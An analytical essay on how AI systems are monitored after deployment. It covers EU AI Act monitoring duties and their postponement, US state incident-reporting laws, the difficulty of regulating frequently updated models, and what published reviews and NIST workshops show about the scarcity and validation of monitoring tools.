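Each provider must include a written monitoring plan in its technical documentation. The original Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, required the Commission to set a binding template for the plan. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to stop prescribing a harmonised plan to give companies more flexibility, according to a summary published by the Austrian Parliament. The final law keeps a template but makes it voluntary, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish it. Companies can fit their plans to their own products, but authorities will find it harder to compare plans.

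The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed most high-risk duties. The main dates are now:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance and template for monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules begin for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules begin for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
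| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply |

A provider of hiring software could therefore receive the template only three months before it had to comply.

The starting date for Article 72 is less clear. The Omnibus postponed the sections of the Act that define high-risk systems and set their requirements, but Article 72 is in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* concludes that the monitoring and incident-reporting duties began on 2 August 2026 for AI in regulated products. That may be formally right, but a provider can hardly monitor compliance with requirements that do not yet apply, so the later dates probably matter more in practice.

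A further exemption covers systems put on the market before the relevant date, except those used by public authorities. The high-risk rules apply to these older systems only if the provider later makes a significant change to their design. This spares companies from reassessing every old product, but it also gives them a reason to leave those products unchanged. A hiring tool that went on sale in November 2027 could stay exempt from the monitoring duty as long as its design stayed the same, even if its accuracy fell every year. A company that redesigned the tool to correct the decline could lose the exemption.

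Providers must also report serious incidents to national authorities. Under the Omnibus, these reports go to the Commission's AI Office instead in many cases where one company made both the system and the general-purpose model behind it.

### Rules for the largest models

The AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this.

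Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to monitor their models after release and give independent evaluators access to them. They also agree to update their risk reports when the reasons for considering a model safe no longer hold, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models. They must report a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm. The Omnibus notes that following the code does not create a legal presumption that a developer complies with the Act.

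California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if one poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, so the law covers some use before public release.

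New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours for reporting a safety incident.

Neither state requires a developer to get approval before updating a model. Incident reporting suits systems that change often because the deadline runs from the discovery of harm, regardless of the size of the last update. But reporting starts only after somebody notices the harm. Like the EU's rule on reassessment, California's duty to publish raises the question of how much a developer can change before the modification is substantial.

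### A model that changes every five hours

Cursor releases a new version of its programming model, Composer, about every five hours. Composer writes code, so it is not a medical device, and in ordinary use it is not a high-risk system under the AI Act. But a company might want to update a medical or hiring model as often, which would mean about 1,750 versions a year.

A predetermined plan could in principle cover updates every five hours, because software can run a fixed protocol that often. Testing each version reliably is harder. If the company that makes the X-ray software tested each version on 400 new images of collapsed lungs, it would need about 700,000 images a year. If it reused the same 400, it would gradually select versions that happened to do well on those images.

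Some bad versions would also pass. If one version in 20 fell below the required standard and the test missed 5 per cent of those, about four bad versions a year would reach hospitals, though each would normally be in use for only five hours.

The plan would also have to specify how the company trains the model. When Composer began to ask unnecessary questions, Cursor changed the training reward. If a medical company made such a change, it would probably fall outside the plan unless the company had described it in advance. The company could stop updating while it prepared a new submission, but that would leave patients with the faulty version or an older one.

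Under the EU's approach, the company would have to complete 1,750 assessments a year if every update counted as substantial, which would be unworkable. If no update did, the model could change greatly over a year through steps that were each too small to require an assessment. The exception for systems that continue to learn would help only if the provider could say in advance how much the model might change.

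Both approaches could handle fast updates better if they limited how much a system could change in total. A regulator could require the company to compare every version with the originally assessed one and stop releasing updates once the difference passed a set amount. It could also require slower releases for systems such as hiring software, where it may take months to learn whether the outputs were correct.

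### Duties without proven methods

Some lawyers and engineers object that governments have imposed monitoring duties before anybody knows how to fulfil them. Gauci (2026), in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, argues that the AI Act requires more than companies can technically do. He points to the shortage of ground truth in live use, the lack of a standard way to detect drift in systems whose answers vary, and disagreement over what counts as an incident. He relies on NIST's report, in which Rao and colleagues call validated methods nascent, but he goes further and writes that there are none.

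The EU's decision to postpone the rules partly supports this objection. The Omnibus attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities, which had made compliance more expensive than legislators expected. A duty without an agreed method may also encourage paperwork. A company could measure and record whatever was easiest and learn nothing about whether its system was harming people.

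The usual reply is that companies will not pay for better methods until they have to monitor their systems. Some evidence supports this. In September 2025, before the Act's incident-reporting duty applied, the Commission published a draft guide and a reporting form, according to *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The duty gave officials a reason to work on one of the gaps that Gauci describes. In the United States, the FDA's 2019 proposal drew many comments and strong interest from manufacturers years before the agency finished its guidance. Neither example shows that the resulting methods work. A reporting form, for instance, can standardise what companies report without helping them notice more incidents.

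The objection is stronger against some duties than others. A provider does not need new science to record which version produced each result, check a random sample against the correct answers or report a death. Article 72 leaves the choice of method to the provider and requires only a proportionate effort, so a company could begin with these steps. A fine for failing to detect subtle drift in a chatbot would be harder to justify, because experts do not agree on how to measure it. Legislators could therefore apply the simpler duties now and add numerical standards for the rest as researchers test the methods. Postponing every duty until the methods are ready would also delay collecting the records that researchers need to test them.

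## Whether the tools for continuous oversight are lacking

To monitor an AI system, a company needs tools such as software that records each request, a statistical test for drift, or a checklist for the people who review the results. Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University provide the main evidence that such tools are scarce. They sorted 226 tools for responsible AI by the stages of development each addresses and found relatively few for deployment and monitoring. But Rao and colleagues, writing for NIST, describe the market for monitoring tools as "quickly expanding", with both commercial and open-source products.

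Both can be right, because the Carnegie Mellon team searched academic databases for work on ethics and governance, and an engineer who sells drift detectors may never publish in either field. A company can also easily buy a monitoring product without having any evidence that it works.

### What the Carnegie Mellon review counted

Kuehnert and colleagues began their search with words such as "framework", "responsible", "governance" and "stakeholder". They then added related terms from the first results, including "transparency", "assurance", "auditing", "risk management" and "ethics". They combined these terms with "AI" and then with "machine learning", and for each combination collected the top 100 papers from Google Scholar and from Scopus, a database of academic publications.

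Removing duplicates left 1,313 papers. Five were earlier reviews, and the team added the tools from those to its list. It excluded the many papers about using AI for some purpose, such as auditing a company's accounts, which left 416. To count as a tool, a work then had to offer a concrete method, such as code, a questionnaire or a detailed guide, and make clear who should use it or which stage it addressed. It also had to be in English, publicly available and made specifically for responsible AI. The team rejected statements of principle, works for governments, and works that were too narrow, such as those covering a single type of model at one stage.

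This left 226 tools. Kuehnert and colleagues call 82 of them (36.3 per cent) validated, because the documentation mentioned some check of whether the tool was usable or effective. They give the number of unvalidated tools as 151, which must be a slip, since 226 minus 82 is 144, and 144 matches the 63.7 per cent they report.

The table shows how many validated tools address each stage. The numbers of tools follow from the published percentages.

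| Stage | Validated tools | Share of the 82 |
|---|---|---|
| Value proposition | 14 | 17.1% |
| Problem formulation | 27 | 32.9% |
| Data collection | 41 | 50.0% |
| Data processing | 44 | 53.7% |
| Statistical modelling | 49 | 59.8% |
| Testing | 39 | 47.6% |
| Validation | 42 | 51.2% |
| Deployment | 19 | 23.2% |
| Monitoring | 22 | 26.8% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because the average tool addresses between three and four stages. Because of this overlap, the table does not show how many tools address at least one of deployment and monitoring. The number is between 22, if every deployment tool also covers monitoring, and 41, if none does.

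Kuehnert and colleagues also list the validated tools by stage. That list has 20 tools under deployment (one more than the percentage implies), 22 under monitoring, and nine under both. The number of tools that address at least one of the two stages is therefore

$$20+22-9=33$$

or 40 per cent of the 82. In the same list, 48 tools, or 59 per cent, address testing or validation, the two stages just before release. This is a fairer comparison than setting monitoring alone against statistical modelling. There is still a gap, but it is smaller than the headline percentages suggest.

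Only three validated tools cover both value proposition and monitoring, according to Kuehnert and colleagues. Such a tool could help a company check whether a system in use delivers what the company built it for. Two of the three, the US Government Accountability Office's accountability framework and Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist, cover all nine stages. Both rely heavily on questions. A checklist can prompt Airbnb to ask whether its assistant promises more wrong refunds than it used to, but someone still has to count those promises to answer the question.

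### What the search could miss

The search terms Kuehnert and colleagues list do not include "monitoring", "drift" or "observability". Their search could have found a paper on detecting drift in hospital models only if it also used a term such as "governance" or "risk management". Their requirement that a tool be designed for responsible AI would have excluded more, including the population stability index, which helps banks notice that their applicants have changed, and Netflix's test for faulty software releases.

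Excluding narrow tools may also have reduced the count for monitoring. Rao and colleagues report that the right measures depend heavily on the use, so a good monitoring tool may well cover only one type of model at one stage, and the team rejected that kind of work. It is hard to know how much difference this made, because the rule also excluded narrow tools for the other stages.

*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) catalogued 390 tools for auditing AI systems. It was one of the five reviews that the Carnegie Mellon team worked through, but the team's final list, from all sources, has 226 tools, so the team must have left out at least 164 of the 390. A researcher with different but equally sensible rules for which tools to include could have reached quite different percentages.

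The team's labelling also matters because it records the stage a tool addresses, which may differ from the stage at which people use it. The team illustrates this rule with model cards, which are short documents that describe a model's intended use and limits. It assigns them to statistical modelling, although users may read them long after release.

Some of the 22 tools listed under monitoring would not help an engineer watch a live system. They include an ethics checklist, a framework for disclosing AI's environmental and social effects, and an earlier review of ethics tools. Most of the list would be of little use to a hospital that wanted software to alert it when a sepsis model had begun to miss cases.

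A low count also doesn't establish a shortage. If one good program for recording requests could serve ten thousand companies, they wouldn't need fifty. The review is better evidence of what responsible AI researchers have chosen to publish, and they have clearly paid more attention to building models than to running them. It can't show whether a company that wanted to monitor its chatbot could find a product to do so.

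### Validation that seldom tests whether a tool works

Kuehnert and colleagues accepted several kinds of evidence as validation, including experiments, tests of code, pilots in real organisations and hypothetical case studies. The paper that introduced model cards, for example, validated them with two hypothetical case studies. A hypothetical case can show how to fill in a card, but not whether anybody made a better decision after reading one.

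The figure of 36.3 per cent therefore overstates how many tools have evidence of working in practice. It may understate how many have been useful, because the team counted only validation reported in a tool's own documentation, not later studies by other people. They justify this by saying that a busy organisation is unlikely to look for such studies, which seems right.

In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) analysed 37 publications that discussed evaluations of 27 tools. Most evaluations were small, qualitative laboratory studies of usability, meaning how easily people could use the tool. Few considered effectiveness, which Berman and colleagues define as a causal relationship between using the tool and getting the intended outcome. A tool can easily be usable without being effective. For example, Airbnb's engineers might find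 a drift dashboard easy to use but never catch a fault with it.

A buyer could partly test a monitoring tool by planting faults. Suppose a supplier claims that its alarm catches 90 per cent of faults. A hospital inserts 20 known faults into copies of old records, and the alarm catches 18. That matches the claim, but with so few faults the true rate could be anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent. The hospital would need about 140 faults to estimate the rate to within five percentage points either way, and the test would still cover only faults that somebody had already thought of.

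Even a perfect score would show only that the alarm catches every fault, which might make no difference to patients if nobody has time to investigate. To find out whether patients benefit, the hospital would have to compare departments that use the tool with similar ones that don't, and measure how long faults last in each.

Berman and colleagues suggest learning from education, where the US Department of Education's What Works Clearinghouse judges the quality of studies of new curricula and other teaching methods. A similar body for AI tools would save each buyer from doing its own trial. They acknowledge that a narrow demand for evaluation can suppress new ideas, and that people who build responsible-AI tools have few resources. A monitoring product also changes while researchers study it, so a two-year trial might produce results for a version that the supplier no longer sells.

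### What practitioners say they lack

Rao and colleagues put the question to people who do the work, in three online workshops that NIST held in April and May 2025. One was for 33 people from federal agencies, one for 26 outside experts, and one for 157 members of NIST's AI Consortium. (These add up to 216, although the report also gives a total of more than 250.) About 200 came from universities and industry. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes and are close to verbatim. The team also reviewed 87 papers, with a cut-off in June 2025.

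This method can identify obstacles, but it is a poor way to measure how common they are. The organisers asked participants in the two smaller workshops about open questions, gaps, barriers and concerns. Only one of the six questions covered what organisations already monitored, and it also covered gaps, so participants whose monitoring worked well had little reason to say so.

Many participants wanted standards. One complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against", and others said it was often unclear what to measure. Suppose that support staff correct 400 of 10,000 drafts, 100 because the refund is wrong and 300 because the tone is too stiff. The error rate is 4 per cent if every correction counts as an error, but 1 per cent if only wrong refunds do. If two products defined errors in these different ways, a manager could not tell which was better by comparing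 their error rates.

The same problem makes monitoring software harder to build. A participant said that when measures are calculated differently for each use, engineers cannot easily offer monitoring as a feature of a shared platform. Formal standards do not yet solve this. Rao and colleagues cite a researcher who found that the international standards he assessed define an AI system differently from the EU's AI Act.

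Some of the other obstacles are less about software. No product can supply a baseline that nobody recorded before release, or decide how large a fall in accuracy should trigger a review. Participants also described companies that collect data from running systems but hardly study it. Another product that collected more data would not help these companies much.

Staff and money are also scarce. Participants said that organisations struggle to hire people who can oversee monitoring, and one warned that a lack of experts could lead to "blind spots and overconfidence". Long tasks by AI agents are especially expensive to check. Studies of how people use a system can also be delayed. One participant said that an organisation can take months to approve a study, even one that is exempt from the usual rules on research with human subjects.

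Companies can learn from one another's failures through several public incident databases, including those of the OECD, the Partnership on AI (a non-profit coalition) and MIT. Each uses its own criteria, so their totals can't be directly added or compared. One workshop participant was still unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. California's reporting duty for the largest models has taken effect since the workshops, but a hospital whose sepsis model has got worse would still have to work out whom to tell.

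The open questions in the NIST report suggest that better software would solve only part of the problem. Of the 16 examples that Rao and colleagues list in a summary table, five are about who should monitor and who should fix what they find. Two are about methods (which measures still work after release, and how to combine automated checks with human ones). Participants also noted that outside evaluations are often one-off, and asked how to sustain them. Other researchers cited in the report ask when a developer may stop re-evaluating a model, for instance after withdrawing it or releasing a more powerful one.

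The shortage of methods may be smaller than it looks. Rao and colleagues cite Kemell and colleagues, who suspect that useful work exists in "relevant research that is simply framed differently". Engineers have monitored software for decades, and statisticians have studied drift under several names. A team that searched only for AI monitoring could miss much of this work, as the Carnegie Mellon team probably did. However, the older tools meet only some of the needs of advanced systems.

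### What a product can record

A participant in the NIST workshops asked whether commercial monitoring tools were available and added, "Has anyone assessed them?" Rao and colleagues cite commercial and open-source tools as evidence of a growing market but make no recommendations.

The products a buyer finds may do quite different jobs. ServiceNow, which sells software for managing work inside companies, has one for AI governance. According to ServiceNow's *AI governance life cycle*, risk analysts and the people responsible for an AI system first assess its impact, classify its risks and define the controls it needs. The software then tracks whether staff have put those controls in place, and a manager approves or blocks deployment. A further phase includes monitoring.

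This gives a company a record of who approved a system, on what conditions and after which checks. But Airbnb could have every approval for its assistant and still not know that the assistant had begun to misapply the refund policy. To find that out, the company would need to have someone who knows the right answers check a sample of real drafts.

Risk Atlas Nexus, an open-source library, helps earlier. It brings together lists of risks, benchmarks and controls from IBM, NIST, MIT and elsewhere, according to *GAF-Guard* (2025), a paper about a set of AI agents that use the library. A developer describes the intended use, and the library helps identify and rank the risks, proposes ways to reduce them and recommends benchmarks. For Airbnb's assistant, it might suggest testing for leaks of personal data, which the engineers might otherwise have forgotten to do.

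The library's recommendations can only be as specific as its sources. A public benchmark can test whether a model leaks personal data in general, but it won't contain Airbnb's current policy on late cancellations or the correct refund for a particular guest. The company has to write those tests itself and rewrite them when the policy changes. The library also uses language models for part of its work, so a careful company would check whether the library had missed an obvious risk.

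Products can therefore take over much of the routine work, such as keeping records, sending reminders and repeating tests. They are weakest where the measurement depends on knowledge that only the deployer has. This may be why so many companies with good monitoring built a large part of it themselves. Netflix wrote its own test for faulty releases, Anthropic built Clio, and Airbnb designed its own form for support staff to label drafts. A small clinic does not have the engineers to do the same.

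A product that monitors only the AI system can also miss what people do with its output. Kuehnert and colleagues mention a study by Cheng and Chouldechova of staff who use an algorithm to help screen reports to a child-abuse hotline. Staff who saw the same output did not always make the same decision, and senior workers were more likely to accept a report for further action. An agency that monitored only the algorithm's scores would miss cases where it treated families with identical scores differently.

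### Outside auditors and the people affected

Ojewale and colleagues studied tools for auditors, including journalists, academics and campaigners who work outside the company that runs the system. They collected their 390 tools between August 2022 and September 2023 and sorted them into seven stages of an audit. They also interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organisations, mostly in North America. They counted services and written frameworks as tools, as well as software.

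Of the 390 tools found, many were for evaluating systems and managing standards, but far fewer were for discovering harms, communicating results or pressing for change. Forty-five, or about 12 per cent, were for discovering harms, a category that includes incident databases, hotlines and rewards for people who find faults. Auditors often adapted existing tools for these tasks or built their own.

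The shortage of products seems real, because Ojewale and colleagues searched specifically for more wherever they had few examples. They used Google and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and stopped when they found nothing substantially new. However, the catalogue is mostly in English and from Western organisations, and it ends in 2023, before much of the recent growth in monitoring products.

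More tools would not remove every obstacle, because the auditors also had trouble getting good data and applying consistent methods. Ojewale and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 152 audit practitioners, in which 62 per cent used existing tools but only 7 per cent used a standardised framework for the whole audit. An auditor outside the company may also not be able to measure anything unless the company provides access.

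The Carnegie Mellon and NIST findings partly agree with these, but the three studies overlap. Kuehnert and colleagues drew on the earlier catalogue, and Ryan Steed co-wrote both the audit study and the NIST report. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams with separate data.

Kuehnert and colleagues found even fewer tools for people who use a system or are affected by it. Of the 82 validated tools, 11.0 per cent address end-users and 9.8 per cent address affected communities. The guest whose refund depends on Airbnb's assistant belongs to the second group, since she doesn't use the assistant and may not know that it exists.

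The researchers argue that many of these few tools focus on monitoring and so help people only after harm has occurred. Their examples are a method for detecting whether a developer used someone's writing to train a text-generating model and a browser extension that tells people who may be targeting them with political advertisements. By the time either tool finds something, the person has already lost some privacy.

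Their own list of validated tools does not fit this argument very well. For affected communities, it has two tools under monitoring and five under problem formulation, a much earlier stage. Their worry is more convincing at the start of a project, where they found no validated tool that lets end-users help decide whether an organisation should build a system, and only one for affected communities, Microsoft's Community Jury method.

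Working after release is not a defect in a monitoring tool either. A hotline for reporting wrong refunds could prevent the next hundred mistakes if guests knew about it, even though it would be too late for the first caller.

### Rules for the stages with the fewest tools

Lawmakers have concentrated on the stages where Kuehnert and colleagues found few tools. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to classify documents from AGORA, an archive of laws, standards and other documents about AI that belongs to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The group's *AI lifecycle stages* reports that the documents mention risks most often in connection with deployment and with operation and monitoring. The group concludes that rule-makers tend to favour controls late in a system's life over earlier intervention, and recommends more attention to how data is collected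 and processed.

The Carnegie Mellon team found the opposite pattern among tools. At least half of its validated tools address data collection and at least half address data processing, but only about a quarter address monitoring. A company may therefore find detailed published advice on documenting its training data but much less on fulfilling a duty to monitor.

The two counts are only roughly comparable, since the MIT group used the OECD's six stages and the Carnegie Mellon team used its own nine. A document can also mention a risk without giving instructions for handling it. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), which uses the MIT results, explains that the project scored each document from 1 to 3 on how fully it covered 24 kinds of risk and 14 industries. Good coverage required clear and specific references to the subject and at least several sentences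 of description. A bill could meet that standard by describing the dangers of a failing model at length without specifying how to detect the failure.

The archive contains proposed laws as well as enacted ones, so some of the documents have no legal force. The language model may also have misclassified some of the more than 1,000 documents. Coverage varies by industry, and accommodation is among those with comparatively little, so a home-rental company may find few documents written for businesses like it.

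### Which shortage is which

The evidence suggests that monitoring lacks several different things, and that a new product would provide only some of them. The table gives a judgement on the main needs of a deployer or an outside auditor.

| Need | What exists | What is mainly missing |
|---|---|---|
| Record requests, versions and approvals | Commercial and open-source software | Common formats, so that records from different suppliers fit together |
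| Notice a change in inputs | Established statistical tests | Evidence about which alarms lead to better results |
| Judge whether outputs are right | People who know the work, and model graders | Ground truth, and money to pay for it |
| Discover harms that nobody expected | A few hotlines, incident databases and tools such as Clio | Products, especially for outsiders and affected people |
| Choose between monitoring products | Suppliers' descriptions | Independent trials and agreed measures |
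| Learn from other companies' failures | Several incident databases | Common criteria, and a reason to report |

The clearest shortage is of products that discover unexpected harm. They are hard to sell because the people who most need them are often not the ones who would buy them. A guest won't pay for software to check Airbnb's assistant, and Airbnb might prefer that journalists not have it. Public funders or charities would probably have to pay for these tools.

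For most other needs, validation is the more urgent problem. Kuehnert and colleagues warn that an unvalidated tool can create a false sense of assurance. This danger is particularly serious in monitoring, because a broken alarm stays silent, just as a working one does when the system is healthy. A hospital whose drift detector doesn't work may cancel its monthly review of cases, while a hospital with no detector at least knows that nobody is watching for drift.

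Standards would make validation cheaper, because one trial could inform many buyers if suppliers agreed on what counts as a wrong refund or a missed diagnosis. Each use would need its own standard, and one written too early could lock in a poor measure. It may be easier to start with record formats, such as how to identify a version or link a request across two companies' software, because engineers can agree on those without first agreeing on what a good answer is.

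Incentives are the hardest thing to supply from outside the company. Some customers will not pay for monitoring, and companies have little reason to publish their failures. A free, well-tested tool for reporting incidents would not solve either problem. A buyer as large as a national health service could create these incentives by refusing to buy a system unless its supplier shared failure reports and let the buyer plant faults to test the alarms.
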